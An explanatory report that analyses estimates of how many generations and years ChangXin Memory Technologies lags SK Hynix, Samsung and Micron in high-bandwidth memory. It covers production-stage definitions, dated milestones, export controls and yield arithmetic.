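# How far China's CXMT trails SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in high-bandwidth memory

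## What counts as a generation, and what "years behind" means

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin DRAM dies stacked on a base die and connected vertically through the silicon. The stack sits next to an AI processor and sends it data over a thousand or more connections at once. Without HBM, AI processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the business. In December 2024 the US government restricted exports to China of HBM and many of the tools for making it. Since then, Chinese chip designers have had a strong reason to want a domestic supplier, and CXMT is the leading candidate.

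In late 2026 CXMT is trying to bring HBM3E into production, while the three leaders already sell its successor, HBM4. Common estimates put the gap at one generation and three to five years, but such figures are hard to compare without knowing what each one measures. *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet Newsway, gives one generation and three years in its headline but three to five years, in yield and performance, in its summary.

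### The leaders' products up to December 2026

Each HBM generation is a version of the product that moves more data per second than the last. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, defines the interface. Makers compete on speed, the number of dies in a stack, and the manufacturing process, or node, for the DRAM dies. The node names run from older to newer as 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ.

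| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Dies per stack | DRAM node | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 4 to 8 | 20 nm (Samsung) | January 2016 | 2018 | – |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 8 | – | – | July 2020 | – |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | up to 12 | 1z is enough | – | June 2022 | skipped |
| HBM3E | about 1.2 TB/s | 8 or 12 | 1β (Micron) | – | March 2024 | February 2024 |
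| HBM4 | 2 TB/s in the standard, 2.8 to 3.3 TB/s in products | 12, with 16 planned | 1b (SK Hynix), 1c (Samsung) | February 2026 | second quarter of 2026 | March 2026 |

The last three columns give the start of mass production. A dash means that the table has no maker's own figure to go on.

Samsung (2016) announced its HBM2 in January 2016. An SK Hynix company history dates the release of its HBM2 to 2018 and the start of HBM3 to June 2022. The HBM2E date comes from SK Hynix's announcement of 2 July 2020, which Lee reported in *SK Hynix Begins Mass Production of Ultra-High-Speed DRAM 'HBM2E'*. Micron (2024) announced volume production of HBM3E on 26 February 2024, and SK Hynix (2024) followed on 18 March.

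The HBM4 dates are less consistent. In September 2025 SK Hynix announced that it had set up the "world's first mass production system" for HBM4, in wording carried by StorageNewsletter. Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Does It Again... 'World's First' Mass Production of HBM4* reported this as the start of mass production. But *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027* (Song and Choi, 2026) reports that on its July 2026 earnings call SK Hynix dated the start to the second quarter of 2026, at least six months after the announcement.

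Samsung (2026) claimed on 12 February to be the first in the industry to mass-produce and commercially ship HBM4. According to Asia Economy's *Samsung formalizes first mass production and shipment of HBM4*, SK Hynix and Micron answered that they were "already mass-producing" it. Micron (2026) announced high-volume production on 16 March, and S&P Global (2026) dates Micron's first HBM4 shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform to the same month. In July, Sherri Wang (2026), in *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*, relayed a claim from industry sources that Nvidia had so far bought only evaluation samples from Samsung. If so, five months after announcing mass production, Samsung still had no volume order for HBM4 from Nvidia, the most important buyer.

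By the autumn, HBM4 was selling in quantity. According to company reports from October collected in *HBM3E vs HBM4*, an explainer for investors (Sean, 2026), HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM sales, SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter, and HBM3E still accounted for most of Micron's shipments in fiscal year 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix are also preparing an eight-high HBM4 for Nvidia, with volume shipments planned to begin in the second quarter of 2027 (Sherri Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

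The next version, HBM4E, exists as samples. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* that SK Hynix shipped its first samples in June 2026, about three weeks after Samsung. Neither company had announced volume production at that point. SK Hynix and Micron are both aiming for 2027, and Micron will build its HBM4E on the 1γ node.

### How many steps

SK Hynix counts every version as a generation. Its March 2024 release describes HBM3E as both an extension of HBM3 and the fifth generation of HBM. By that count, HBM4 is the sixth. JEDEC has named fewer versions. Shilov (2023) noted in *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* that "HBM2E" was never an official product name, and that JEDEC had not yet approved any faster version of HBM3 when Micron and SK Hynix were already promoting theirs.

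There is a case for counting generations either with or without the E versions. HBM3E keeps HBM3's 1,024-bit interface and fits into systems designed for HBM3, while HBM4 doubles the interface to 2,048 bits and the number of independent channels to 32. The whole-number versions are therefore the bigger jumps for engineers who design the interface, but the E versions matter about as much to anyone who wants a faster AI chip. Bandwidth per stack rose by a factor of 1.8 from HBM2 to HBM2E, by almost the same factor from HBM2E to HBM3, and by roughly 1.5 from HBM3 to HBM3E. Since the makers count the E versions, an estimate that leaves them out without saying so will make CXMT look closer than it is.

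In December 2024, Ray Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2 that year and was six to eight years, or three generations, behind. If that start date is right, CXMT was eight years behind Samsung, which began in 2016, and six years behind SK Hynix, which began in 2018. Both figures are correct, and the two-year range comes entirely from which leader CXMT is compared with.

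CXMT's HBM2 is one, two, three or four generations behind, depending on whether the E versions count as generations and whether the comparison is with the leaders' newest product in mass production or the newest one sampled. The newest in mass production in 2024 was HBM3E, which is three steps above HBM2 (HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E), or one step if only whole numbers count. By about March 2025 SK Hynix was supplying samples of HBM4, which is four steps above HBM2, or two if only whole numbers count.

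The remaining choice is which stage counts as CXMT reaching a generation. The first stage is sampling, when a maker sends early units to customers. In qualification, customers test whether the stacks work in their systems, and a product can stay at this stage for a long time. In July 2024, for example, Samsung's HBM3 had passed Nvidia's qualification tests but its HBM3E had not, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix to supply 12-layer HBM3E to Nvidia in Q4*. Risk production is small-scale manufacture before the process and the product have fully qualified. Mass production is regular manufacture for sale, but each company decides what volume counts.

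These stages can be many months apart. Micron was sampling its HBM3E in July 2023 and announced volume production seven months later. SK Hynix took more than a year to get from HBM4 samples to what it now calls the start of mass production. Comparing CXMT's samples with a leader's mass production therefore understates CXMT's lag by roughly seven months to a year, even if every date is right.

How far CXMT trails in late 2026 depends heavily on which production stage counts. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put the company's newest product at risk production in September, with mass production possible in 2027. If risk production counts, CXMT is one step behind HBM4. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. By that standard, CXMT has no generation to count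 from, not even HBM2. This seems to conflict with the claim that CXMT began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, though the two writers may well have very different volumes in mind.

### From steps to years

At SK Hynix's pace, "one generation behind" could mean two years or four, depending on whether HBM2E and HBM3E count as generations. The company went from HBM2 in 2018 to HBM2E in 2020, HBM3 in 2022, HBM3E in 2024 and HBM4 in 2026, or one step about every two years. If only HBM2, HBM3 and HBM4 count, each generation took four years.

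The conversion describes how fast a leader released new products, though, and a follower can skip a generation. Micron went from HBM2E directly to a product it first called "HBM3 Gen2", as Tom's Hardware's *Micron's New HBM3 Gen2 is World's Fastest at 1.2 TB/s* reported in July 2023. That product is now called HBM3E. Micron never released an ordinary HBM3, so in the summer of 2023 it was a full step behind SK Hynix, which had been mass-producing HBM3 for a year. At two years a step, Micron should have needed until about 2025 to catch up, but it announced volume production of HBM3E in February 2024, three weeks before SK Hynix did.

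Micron had advantages that CXMT lacks, above all a 1β DRAM process and free access to foreign equipment, so its jump cannot be used to predict CXMT's progress. It does show that a gap of one generation does not always equal the same number of years.

Planned dates are also unreliable, even for the leaders. SK Hynix planned to start mass production of HBM2 in the third quarter of 2016, according to TweakTown's *SK Hynix hits mass production of 4GB HBM2 in Q3* (2016). In August 2017, Shilov (2017) reported in *SK Hynix* that the company was still preparing, with its first commercial chips due later that year. A lag measured from a leader's actual date to CXMT's planned one can easily be a year too short.

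The lag in years is the time that passed between a leader reaching a milestone and CXMT reaching the same one. Time to catch up is a forecast, and it depends on how fast both sides move from now on. Suppose, as a made-up case, that the leaders advance one step every two years and a follower is three steps, or six years, behind. If the follower also needs two years per step, it stays six years behind. If it needs a year and a half per step, it catches up after 18 years, and if it needs one year, it catches up after six.

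Forecasters also differ on what CXMT has to catch up with. Reaching the product that the leaders sell today is much easier than reaching whatever they will be selling by then. The follower that needs one year per step reaches the leaders' current product in three years but takes six to catch the leaders themselves. Ray Wang's article includes a forecast of the easier kind, in which CXMT matches the advanced HBM of 2024 in six to eight years. The article also estimates CXMT's lag at six to eight years, but that is a separate claim.

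Some analysts compare DRAM nodes instead of HBM products. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) put CXMT on 1z while the leaders were shipping 1γ, three nodes ahead, and put the leaders more than two generations ahead in HBM. The node lag affects the dies CXMT can put into a stack, but it is only a loose guide to the lag in HBM. Makers don't always use their newest node for HBM. Samsung builds HBM4 on 1c, while SK Hynix builds it on 1b, according to The Component Club's *SK hynix Completes HBM4 Development and Prepares for Mass Production* (2025). CXMT's 1z is therefore three nodes behind the dies in Samsung's HBM4 and two behind those in SK Hynix's. Zakaria also considers 1z good enough for everything up to HBM3. A company with suitable dies still has to make the base die and bond the stack together, which require separate skills and have their own delays.

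Nodes matter more for forecasting CXMT's lag than for measuring it today. Zakaria expected CXMT to reach 1β with the equipment it can buy but to stall at 1γ. Even Micron turned to EUV lithography at that node, and export controls keep EUV machines, the most advanced chip-patterning equipment, out of China. Micron's HBM4E will use 1γ. If Zakaria is right, CXMT could shorten its lag for several more years and still have no foreseeable date for catching up while the controls last.

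## From HBM2 to a claimed gap of three to four years, 2024 to mid-2025

### Did CXMT mass-produce HBM2 in 2024?

The estimate that CXMT was six to eight years behind assumes the company began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024. That date comes from August 2024 news reports, which were based on little evidence.

By May 2024 CXMT had developed HBM samples with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging and testing company, and was showing them to potential customers, according to TrendForce's *Progress Made in Chinese Consortium’s Development of HBM* (2024), which summarizes a Reuters report. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that CXMT had started buying HBM equipment and would need one to two years to reach mass production.

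Around the start of August, the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes published "CXMT begins mass producing HBM2". Other outlets repeated the news within days, probably all relying on that one report. TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) attributed it to Tom's Hardware and unnamed industry sources, and added that HBM2 would be about two years early "if confirmed". The Asia Business Daily's *China Accelerates HBM2 Mass Production* attributed it to DigiTimes and cautioned that yield and output were uncertain.

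DigiTimes's summary doesn't support its headline. Wu (2024), in *Weekly news roundup*, described CXMT as still building its HBM production lines, with some equipment already in and more orders possible later in the year. According to another item in the roundup, the lines were in Beijing and Hefei and were meant to make eight-high HBM2. CXMT may have been making small quantities elsewhere, but it could not have been mass-producing HBM on lines that were still under construction.

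The claim that CXMT was two years early is also weakly supported. The 2026 target for HBM2 in TrendForce's May headline was for a Chinese consortium rather than CXMT, and Nikkei's estimate already included a possible start in 2025.

By the end of the year, a different account was circulating. TrendForce's *Chinese DRAM Giant CXMT Reportedly Achieves 80% DDR5 Yield* (2024) relayed, from two technology news sites, an analyst report that customers were testing samples of CXMT's HBM2 and that low-volume production would begin by mid-2025. MyDrivers, one of the sites, also dated CXMT's first purchases of HBM2 equipment to the third quarter of 2024, the quarter when mass production had supposedly begun. This account is also second-hand, but it fits the half-built production lines much better. If it is right, CXMT reached HBM2 seven years after SK Hynix and nine after Samsung, and only in low volume.

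Sources disagree on how much Huawei's Ascend 910 series of AI chips relies on CXMT's HBM, and no known teardown or company statement has settled the question. MyDrivers described the series as relying on it. But in April 2025, Wang wrote in *Mapping China's HBM Advances* that the Ascend 910B and 910C mainly used HBM2E, most of it from Samsung.

CXMT's later filings for its stock market listing also don't support the claim that it began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. This is weak evidence, because CXMT has obvious reasons not to advertise HBM to Washington. The sales figures are stronger evidence. According to Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, ordinary DRAM for phones, computers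 and servers brought in 98% of CXMT's 2025 revenue. Everything else the company sold brought in about 2%, or roughly $170 million, more than a year after HBM2 had supposedly entered mass production.

In August 2024 The Asia Business Daily reported that CXMT was considering an HBM line for 50,000 wafers a month, two and a half times Micron's HBM capacity at the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. So CXMT was probably making some HBM by then, but on about a tenth of the scale it had reportedly considered.

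In the same Korean article, Kim Yang-peng, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, gave one of the lowest estimates of the period. Kim thought the gap could narrow to two or three years if proper equipment reached China, but admitted to not knowing how China had built up its HBM production and expected the yield to be inferior. Four months later, the US government set out to keep that equipment from reaching China.

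### The December 2024 controls and CSIS's position

The US export controls of 2 December 2024 effectively banned sales to China of HBM2E and everything newer, including sales by Samsung and SK Hynix, whose factories use American equipment. HBM2 could still be sold under strict conditions on who bought it and for what. The controls also restricted advanced tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through an HBM stack.

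Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought the package had a large gap. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, he pointed out that the government had left CXMT off the Entity List, its register of companies that need a license to buy American goods, even though CXMT was one of only two Chinese companies with "a credible path" to advanced HBM. CXMT had reportedly been buying HBM equipment since February 2024, and nobody could take that equipment back. Allen also considered the lack of EUV lithography less damaging in memory than in processors, since Micron had stayed competitive without it. And Chinese toolmakers were making faster progress in etching and deposition, which are used to make through-silicon vias, than in lithography.

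These arguments concern where CXMT was heading. Allen wrote only that, according to "some reports", it was already producing HBM2. In March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen named CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, XMC, as the HBM suppliers in a Huawei-led alliance that had made "strategically significant progress". But the details of that progress concern processors, and Huawei's HBM was a stockpile of at least a year's supply, bought mostly from Samsung.

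Allen gave no figure for CXMT's HBM lag in either report. The second quotes an estimate by the chief executive of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, that the EUV ban sets China back "10 to 15 years", but that estimate is not specific to HBM.

### How six to eight years became three to four

Ray Wang, the Washington-based analyst who estimated in December 2024 that CXMT was six to eight years behind, blamed the lag more on underinvestment than on export controls. HBM looked like a small market until about 2022. Samsung even dissolved its HBM team in 2019, and CXMT concentrated on ordinary DRAM. If CXMT is behind mainly because it started late, it may catch up quickly once it invests in HBM.

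In April 2025 Wang published a much lower estimate, with CXMT "Now Just 3-4 Years Behind" in the headline. It was based on two planned dates. CXMT was reportedly developing HBM3 for mass production in 2026, and Wang thought the first half of that year was realistic. The brokerage Hyundai Motor Securities expected CXMT to push for mass production of HBM3E in 2027. The table shows the gaps between the leaders' dates and CXMT's. Samsung's HBM3 date comes from The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026), which puts it a year after SK Hynix's.

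| Product | CXMT's planned date | Leader's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | first half of 2026 | SK Hynix, June 2022 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| HBM3 | first half of 2026 | Samsung, mid-2023 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| HBM3E | 2027 | SK Hynix, March 2024 | 3 to 4 years |

Wang gets four years by comparing CXMT's plan for HBM3 with SK Hynix's timeline, and three years by doing the same for HBM3E. The arithmetic is correct, but the word "now" is misleading, because in April 2025 CXMT had produced neither product and its newest was still HBM2. By the method used in December 2024, it was still six to eight years behind. Three to four years is how far behind it would be in 2026 or 2027 if everything went to plan.

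The plan required CXMT to get from HBM2 to HBM3 in about two years, whereas SK Hynix had taken about four. CXMT meant to save time by skipping HBM2E. Wang attributes this choice to the market, since most Chinese AI chips already used HBM2E and CXMT's version would have arrived too late to find many buyers. Chinese chip designers also needed memory comparable to the HBM3 in Nvidia's H20, a competing chip that had sold more than a million units in China.

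Wang's estimate was more tentative than the headline. Wang gave "roughly only four years" as a best guess, said the three-year figure held only if the Hyundai date was true, and thought it too early to judge CXMT's HBM3E. Wang also wrote that the plan might slip because CXMT's stock of foreign equipment would probably last only until 2026 or 2027, and the American toolmakers' maintenance staff had been told to leave.

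Some of the supporting evidence was weak. Analysts at SEMICON China, a March 2025 trade fair, had said Chinese companies were working toward the HBM3E specification, but as Wang acknowledged, a development target doesn't mean anyone is close to reaching it. CXMT went on to miss its HBM3 date, which Edaily, a Korean business daily, blamed on low yields and trouble with the through-silicon vias.

### Three years behind in DRAM

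The best physical evidence from this period concerns ordinary DRAM. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, bought a memory module from the Chinese brand Gloway and found CXMT's newest DDR5 chips inside. DDR5 is the current standard for computer memory, and CXMT made these chips on its G4 process, roughly equivalent to the 1z node. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* put CXMT three years behind SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in DRAM. Wang adds that the chip's density was comparable to what the three leaders achieved in 2021, though the die was larger and its yield was unknown.

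The evidence for DDR5 was firmer, because someone had opened a module that anyone could buy. The module showed that CXMT could make the chip, but not how many it could make or at what cost. The December 2024 analyst report put CXMT's DDR5 yield at 80%. The following summer, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* put it just above 50%, after problems at high and low temperatures had forced CXMT to redesign the chip. As of July there was no evidence of volume shipments. Since outsiders couldn't agree on the yield of a product already on sale, their dates for the unreleased HBM3 deserved a lot of caution.

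TechInsights made no claim about HBM, so its three-year estimate doesn't confirm Wang's estimate of three to four years. Estimates from that winter put CXMT three years behind in DRAM and six to eight years behind in HBM.

The two lags can differ this much because good DRAM is only the starting material for HBM. The dies in a stack are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet tougher performance requirements, so Wang and colleagues expect a lower yield from them even on the same node. Dies can also crack or warp during stacking, and bonds can fail. These losses compound because one failure can ruin a whole stack, whereas a failure in packaging ordinary DRAM loses only one chip. In a hypothetical process where each die has a 95% chance of surviving and any failure ruins the stack, 66% of 8-high stacks would work, but only 54% of 12-high ones.

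Samsung's trouble getting its HBM3E past Nvidia's tests, which lasted two years according to Wang, shows how little DRAM skill guarantees.

Wang's April 2025 article relied heavily on the DRAM evidence. Wang argued that CXMT's 1y and 1z nodes were good enough for HBM2E and HBM3, but left out through-silicon vias and bonding, saying these might be easier for Chinese companies than the problems the article discussed. By June 2026 Wang had changed position and, with colleagues, called die stacking "the major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM. This change is a good reason to think the 2025 estimate of CXMT's lag was already too low when it was made.

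### The forecast of HBM3E by mid-2025

SemiAnalysis had already published an even more optimistic forecast by then. In *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking* (2023), a roundup of a December 2023 chip conference, it wrote of CXMT, "We also expect their HBM3E for AI to ship in mid-2025." Wang cites this less firmly, as a January 2024 projection that CXMT's HBM3E "could begin shipping by mid-2025". The roundup refers to 2024 as "next year", so the forecast probably dates from December.

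The whole forecast is that one sentence, which comes at the end of a passage about an experimental CXMT transistor and American equipment sales, with no source or reasoning about HBM. The sentence before it puts CXMT "only a year behind on most commercial forms of DRAM", but TechInsights found a three-year lag a little over a year later. If the HBM forecast was based on that DRAM estimate, it started from too small a lag and left out the difficulty of stacking.

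SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to be shipping HBM3E in June 2025, about 15 months after SK Hynix and Micron started volume production. But that month CXMT was still planning its first HBM3 samples for late in the year, according to Fan and Li in *CXMT's surprise HBM3E sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert*, and was targeting 2027 for HBM3E, according to Liang and Li in *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap*. At the end of August 2026, Notebookcheck reported that CXMT's HBM3E was in risk production with negligible yields.

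## HBM3 samples and missed dates, September 2025 to June 2026

### Two years, or three to four

In September 2025 the South Korean outlet Business Post, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that CXMT might start mass-producing HBM3E in 2026 and narrow the gap with Samsung and SK Hynix to two years, according to Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*. About six weeks later, in October, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* put CXMT's lag in HBM at three to four years.

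SemiAnalysis's own forecast was more cautious than Business Post's version of it. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought it "likely" that CXMT would be able to produce HBM3E in 2026, but gave no volume. Their discussion of CXMT uses the phrase "only a couple years behind" about DDR5. Business Post may have got its two-year figure by applying that phrase to HBM, or by counting from SK Hynix's HBM3E start in March 2024.

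SemiAnalysis also expected CXMT to make only about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. China had already bought 13 million foreign stacks, and CXMT would have needed more than six years at that rate to make as many. CXMT did start risk production of HBM3E in 2026, so the forecast of HBM3E production was right if "produce" covers small trial runs. Even so, a two-year lag in the product would have meant very little for Huawei's supply.

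DIGITIMES had more evidence. It reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners, meeting the late-2025 target it had in June. CXMT next planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Ray Wang had used almost the same planned dates in April to estimate a gap of three to four years, so the October figure is hardly independent confirmation. That figure may also be too low, because development finishes before mass production begins. If CXMT finished developing HBM3E in 2027 and needed another year to start making it, it would be four years behind SK Hynix on that product.

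DIGITIMES said the yield of the HBM3 samples was below the best makers' standards, but also repeated a claim that it was only slightly below Samsung's. That claim is hard to believe because SemiAnalysis estimated the yield at about 25% eight months later.

### Why the gap could narrow and then widen

In a late-2025 article, Zakaria put CXMT more than two generations behind in HBM and three nodes behind in DRAM. Most of the article is about the obstacles CXMT would face. Zakaria divides HBM into the DRAM dies, the base die and the bonding that holds the stack together, and expects a different one to cause trouble at each generation.

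CXMT's difficulty with HBM3 is bonding the stacked dies. It was reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps between dies with a molding compound. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time with a film. MR-MUF is faster and removes heat better, but thin dies warp more easily. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese supplier Namics for its compound, so CXMT has to develop one with another company, which could take years. Experts cited by Zakaria doubted that CXMT's HBM3 yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026. Zakaria expected bonding to delay CXMT but not stop it, because export controls didn't cover the bonding equipment.

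In November 2025, Chen and Li also reported in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT had chosen MR-MUF. But in June 2026, Wang and colleagues still considered it debatable which method CXMT was using.

Zakaria was probably too optimistic about through-silicon vias. He reasoned that the specifications of Chinese etching tools already met the required dimensions, and that CXMT's capacity rivaled that of other large memory makers. But a tool that can etch a narrow enough hole may not do so reliably, and almost all of CXMT's capacity was for ordinary DRAM, which mostly doesn't need these vias. Edaily later blamed the vias for part of the HBM3 delay.

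The base die, which sits at the bottom of the stack and routes signals between the memory and the processor, becomes a problem for CXMT at HBM4. Memory makers used to build it on their own DRAM processes, but for HBM4 SK Hynix and Samsung switched to the logic processes used to make processors. China's leading chip foundry, SMIC, has struggled to get past 7 nm without EUV, and Zakaria's contacts suspected that Taiwan's TSMC would turn CXMT down for political reasons. That leaves CXMT with an older 12 nm logic process or a 1β DRAM process like the one Micron used. Zakaria estimated that a DRAM base die would reduce bandwidth by about 10%.

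Later events suggest that this handicap is smaller than Zakaria thought. He doubted Micron's claim that its HBM4 reached 11 gigabits per second per connection. Nvidia had raised its requirement for the Rubin platform above that speed, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026), but Micron still began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March 2026. However, CXMT would first have to master a 1β process as well as Micron has.

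HBM4E poses two problems for CXMT at once. Even Micron is moving its base die to a logic process at TSMC, and its DRAM dies will use 1γ, the node where Zakaria expects CXMT to stall because it lacks EUV. But he cites estimates that EUV saves about 3 to 5% of yield and 20 to 30% of the process steps, which suggest that making 1γ without EUV would be expensive but possible. The case for a complete stall depends on CXMT's losses being much worse than those estimates.

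If Zakaria is right about the order of these obstacles, CXMT could catch up for a few years and then fall further behind. CXMT can solve the bonding problem at HBM3 with experience, but experience can't replace a machine it isn't allowed to buy. If CXMT reaches HBM3E in 2027 and HBM4 in 2029, it would trail the leaders by about three years on each, compared with at least six years on HBM2. But if the leaders start HBM4E in 2027 as planned and CXMT can't make it, the lag would pass three years in 2030 and grow by a year every year.

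Shim Dae-yong, a professor at Dong-A University who spent 26 years at SK Hynix, was even more pessimistic. In February 2026 he told The Korea Herald that Chinese memory makers were more than five years behind and that the gap might be widening. Many readers saw his estimate in TrendForce's *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years* (2026), but TrendForce's news desk, which works separately from its analysts, was summarizing the newspaper.

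Shim thinks EUV becomes practically indispensable at 1b, one node earlier than Zakaria does. Micron made its equivalent node, 1β, without EUV, which supports Zakaria's view. Shim's other arguments are stronger. Japanese companies control key HBM materials, and the Korean makers have developed memory with customers such as Nvidia and Google for decades. But the summary doesn't include the milestone from which he counts the five years, and the figure covers Chinese memory in general. Other South Korean experts put the lag in DRAM at two to three years that winter, according to Asia News Network's *Korea’s memory fortress under pressure as China advances*.

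### The HBM3 date slips

In mid-2025, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 11* described a strategy that would let CXMT launch HBM3 production "within the year", but by autumn the target had slipped to 2026.

In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relayed a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that CXMT would begin mass production that year. Tom's Hardware itself said production could start in 2026 or 2027 and warned that stacking could limit supply even if CXMT made good dies. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin*, published the same month, placed CXMT's HBM in early verification and said technical barriers and pressure to use Chinese suppliers were delaying mass production. The bulletin's summary doesn't estimate the length of the delay or CXMT's lag in years, and no later TrendForce figure is known.

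ZDNet Korea provided the clearest evidence of a delay. CXMT had aimed for mass production in the first half of 2026, but it had not placed the orders for it and had only enough supplies for sample runs, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. A semiconductor industry source told ZDNet Korea that "mass production within this year appears unlikely". The report probably appeared in April, although some accounts date it to June, because Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* attributed the same news to Korean media on 21 April. Mujtaba's subheading gives the second half of 2026 as the new date, which is more optimistic than the source he quotes.

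Other reports kept the 2026 date. Around May, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean outlet ET News, reported that CXMT would start with 8-high HBM3 in 2026 and add 12-high stacks in 2027. Digital Today, another Korean outlet, gave the end of 2026 as the target. ZDNet Korea's account of what CXMT had bought is a better guide than these reports of its plans, because a company can't start mass production without materials. At the end of July, Edaily reported that CXMT's HBM3 was still at the sample stage.

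If CXMT had started HBM3 production in the first half of 2026, it would have been up to four years behind SK Hynix. Starting in 2027 instead would widen the gap to at least four and a half years.

### Three years or three generations

In early June 2026, when CXMT was still not mass-producing HBM3, Seoul Economic Daily reported that China had cut its HBM lag behind South Korea to about three years and that CXMT had reached technological parity in HBM3. Within days, Clubic repeated the claim in French in *Mémoire HBM3* (2026), and TechNews repeated it in Chinese in *中韓 HBM 技術差距「縮至 3 年」！傳長鑫存儲技術已達 HBM3* (2026) and *中國全力發展 HBM，長鑫存儲與三星、SK 海力士技術落差縮小至三年* (2026).

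*China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years*, an English version by Zafar, gives the gap as three years in the headline but "three generations" in the text. "Generations" is probably a slip, since the other three retellings all give years. Three generations also happens to be a defensible count, because CXMT was sampling HBM3 and Samsung had just started sampling HBM4E, which is three steps above it. The gap is two steps when counted from HBM4, the leaders' newest product in mass production.

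A subheading in Zafar's article also puts CXMT's HBM capacity at 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Digital Today gives that number as CXMT's total capacity and expects a fifth of it, 60,000 wafers a month, to go to HBM.

"Parity" is a generous word for what the report describes. According to Zafar, the newspaper's sources said that CXMT could make HBM3 but that yield was still a constraint. That is parity in the sense of having a working product, which samples can demonstrate. CXMT had no mass-production date to compare with the leaders'. By June 2026, SK Hynix had started mass-producing HBM3 four years earlier and Samsung about three, so CXMT trailed each by at least that long.

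Two days after the first retellings, Wang, by then at SemiAnalysis, gave a higher estimate, putting CXMT about four years behind in HBM and three in ordinary DRAM (Ao, 2026, *Chinese memory firms edge closer to challenging Korea's chip giants*). Four years was the top of his April 2025 range, as one would expect after the HBM3 date slipped.

### What a 25% yield does

SemiAnalysis's long study of CXMT, published on 23 June, gives a much more detailed picture than the news reports. Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to stabilize supply of 8-high HBM3 and had even more trouble with 12-high stacks. For the 8-high version they modeled a front-end yield of 35%, the share of dies on the wafer that work, and a back-end yield of 70%, the share of assembled stacks that work. The combined yield is

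0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%.

Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies. If nothing failed, CXMT would get 62 eight-high stacks from it. At a 35% yield, 175 dies work, enough for about 22 stacks, and about 15 of those survive assembly. An Ascend 910C uses roughly eight stacks, so the wafer supplies enough memory for just under two chips.

The cost of each stack rises just as sharply, because it has to cover about four times as much wafer per working stack as it would with perfect yields, and 1.4 rounds of assembly. A hypothetical competitor with yields of 80% and 90% would have a combined yield of 72% and get almost three times as many working stacks from each wafer.

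By Wang and colleagues' own numbers, CXMT loses more output to bad dies than to die stacking, which they call the major obstacle. Raising the front-end yield by 15 points, to 50%, would bring the combined yield to 35%, compared with 30% for the same improvement in the back-end yield. Stacking matters more as the stacks get taller. If every die adds the same risk, a back-end yield of 70% with eight dies falls to 59% with twelve, and the combined yield drops to about 20%.

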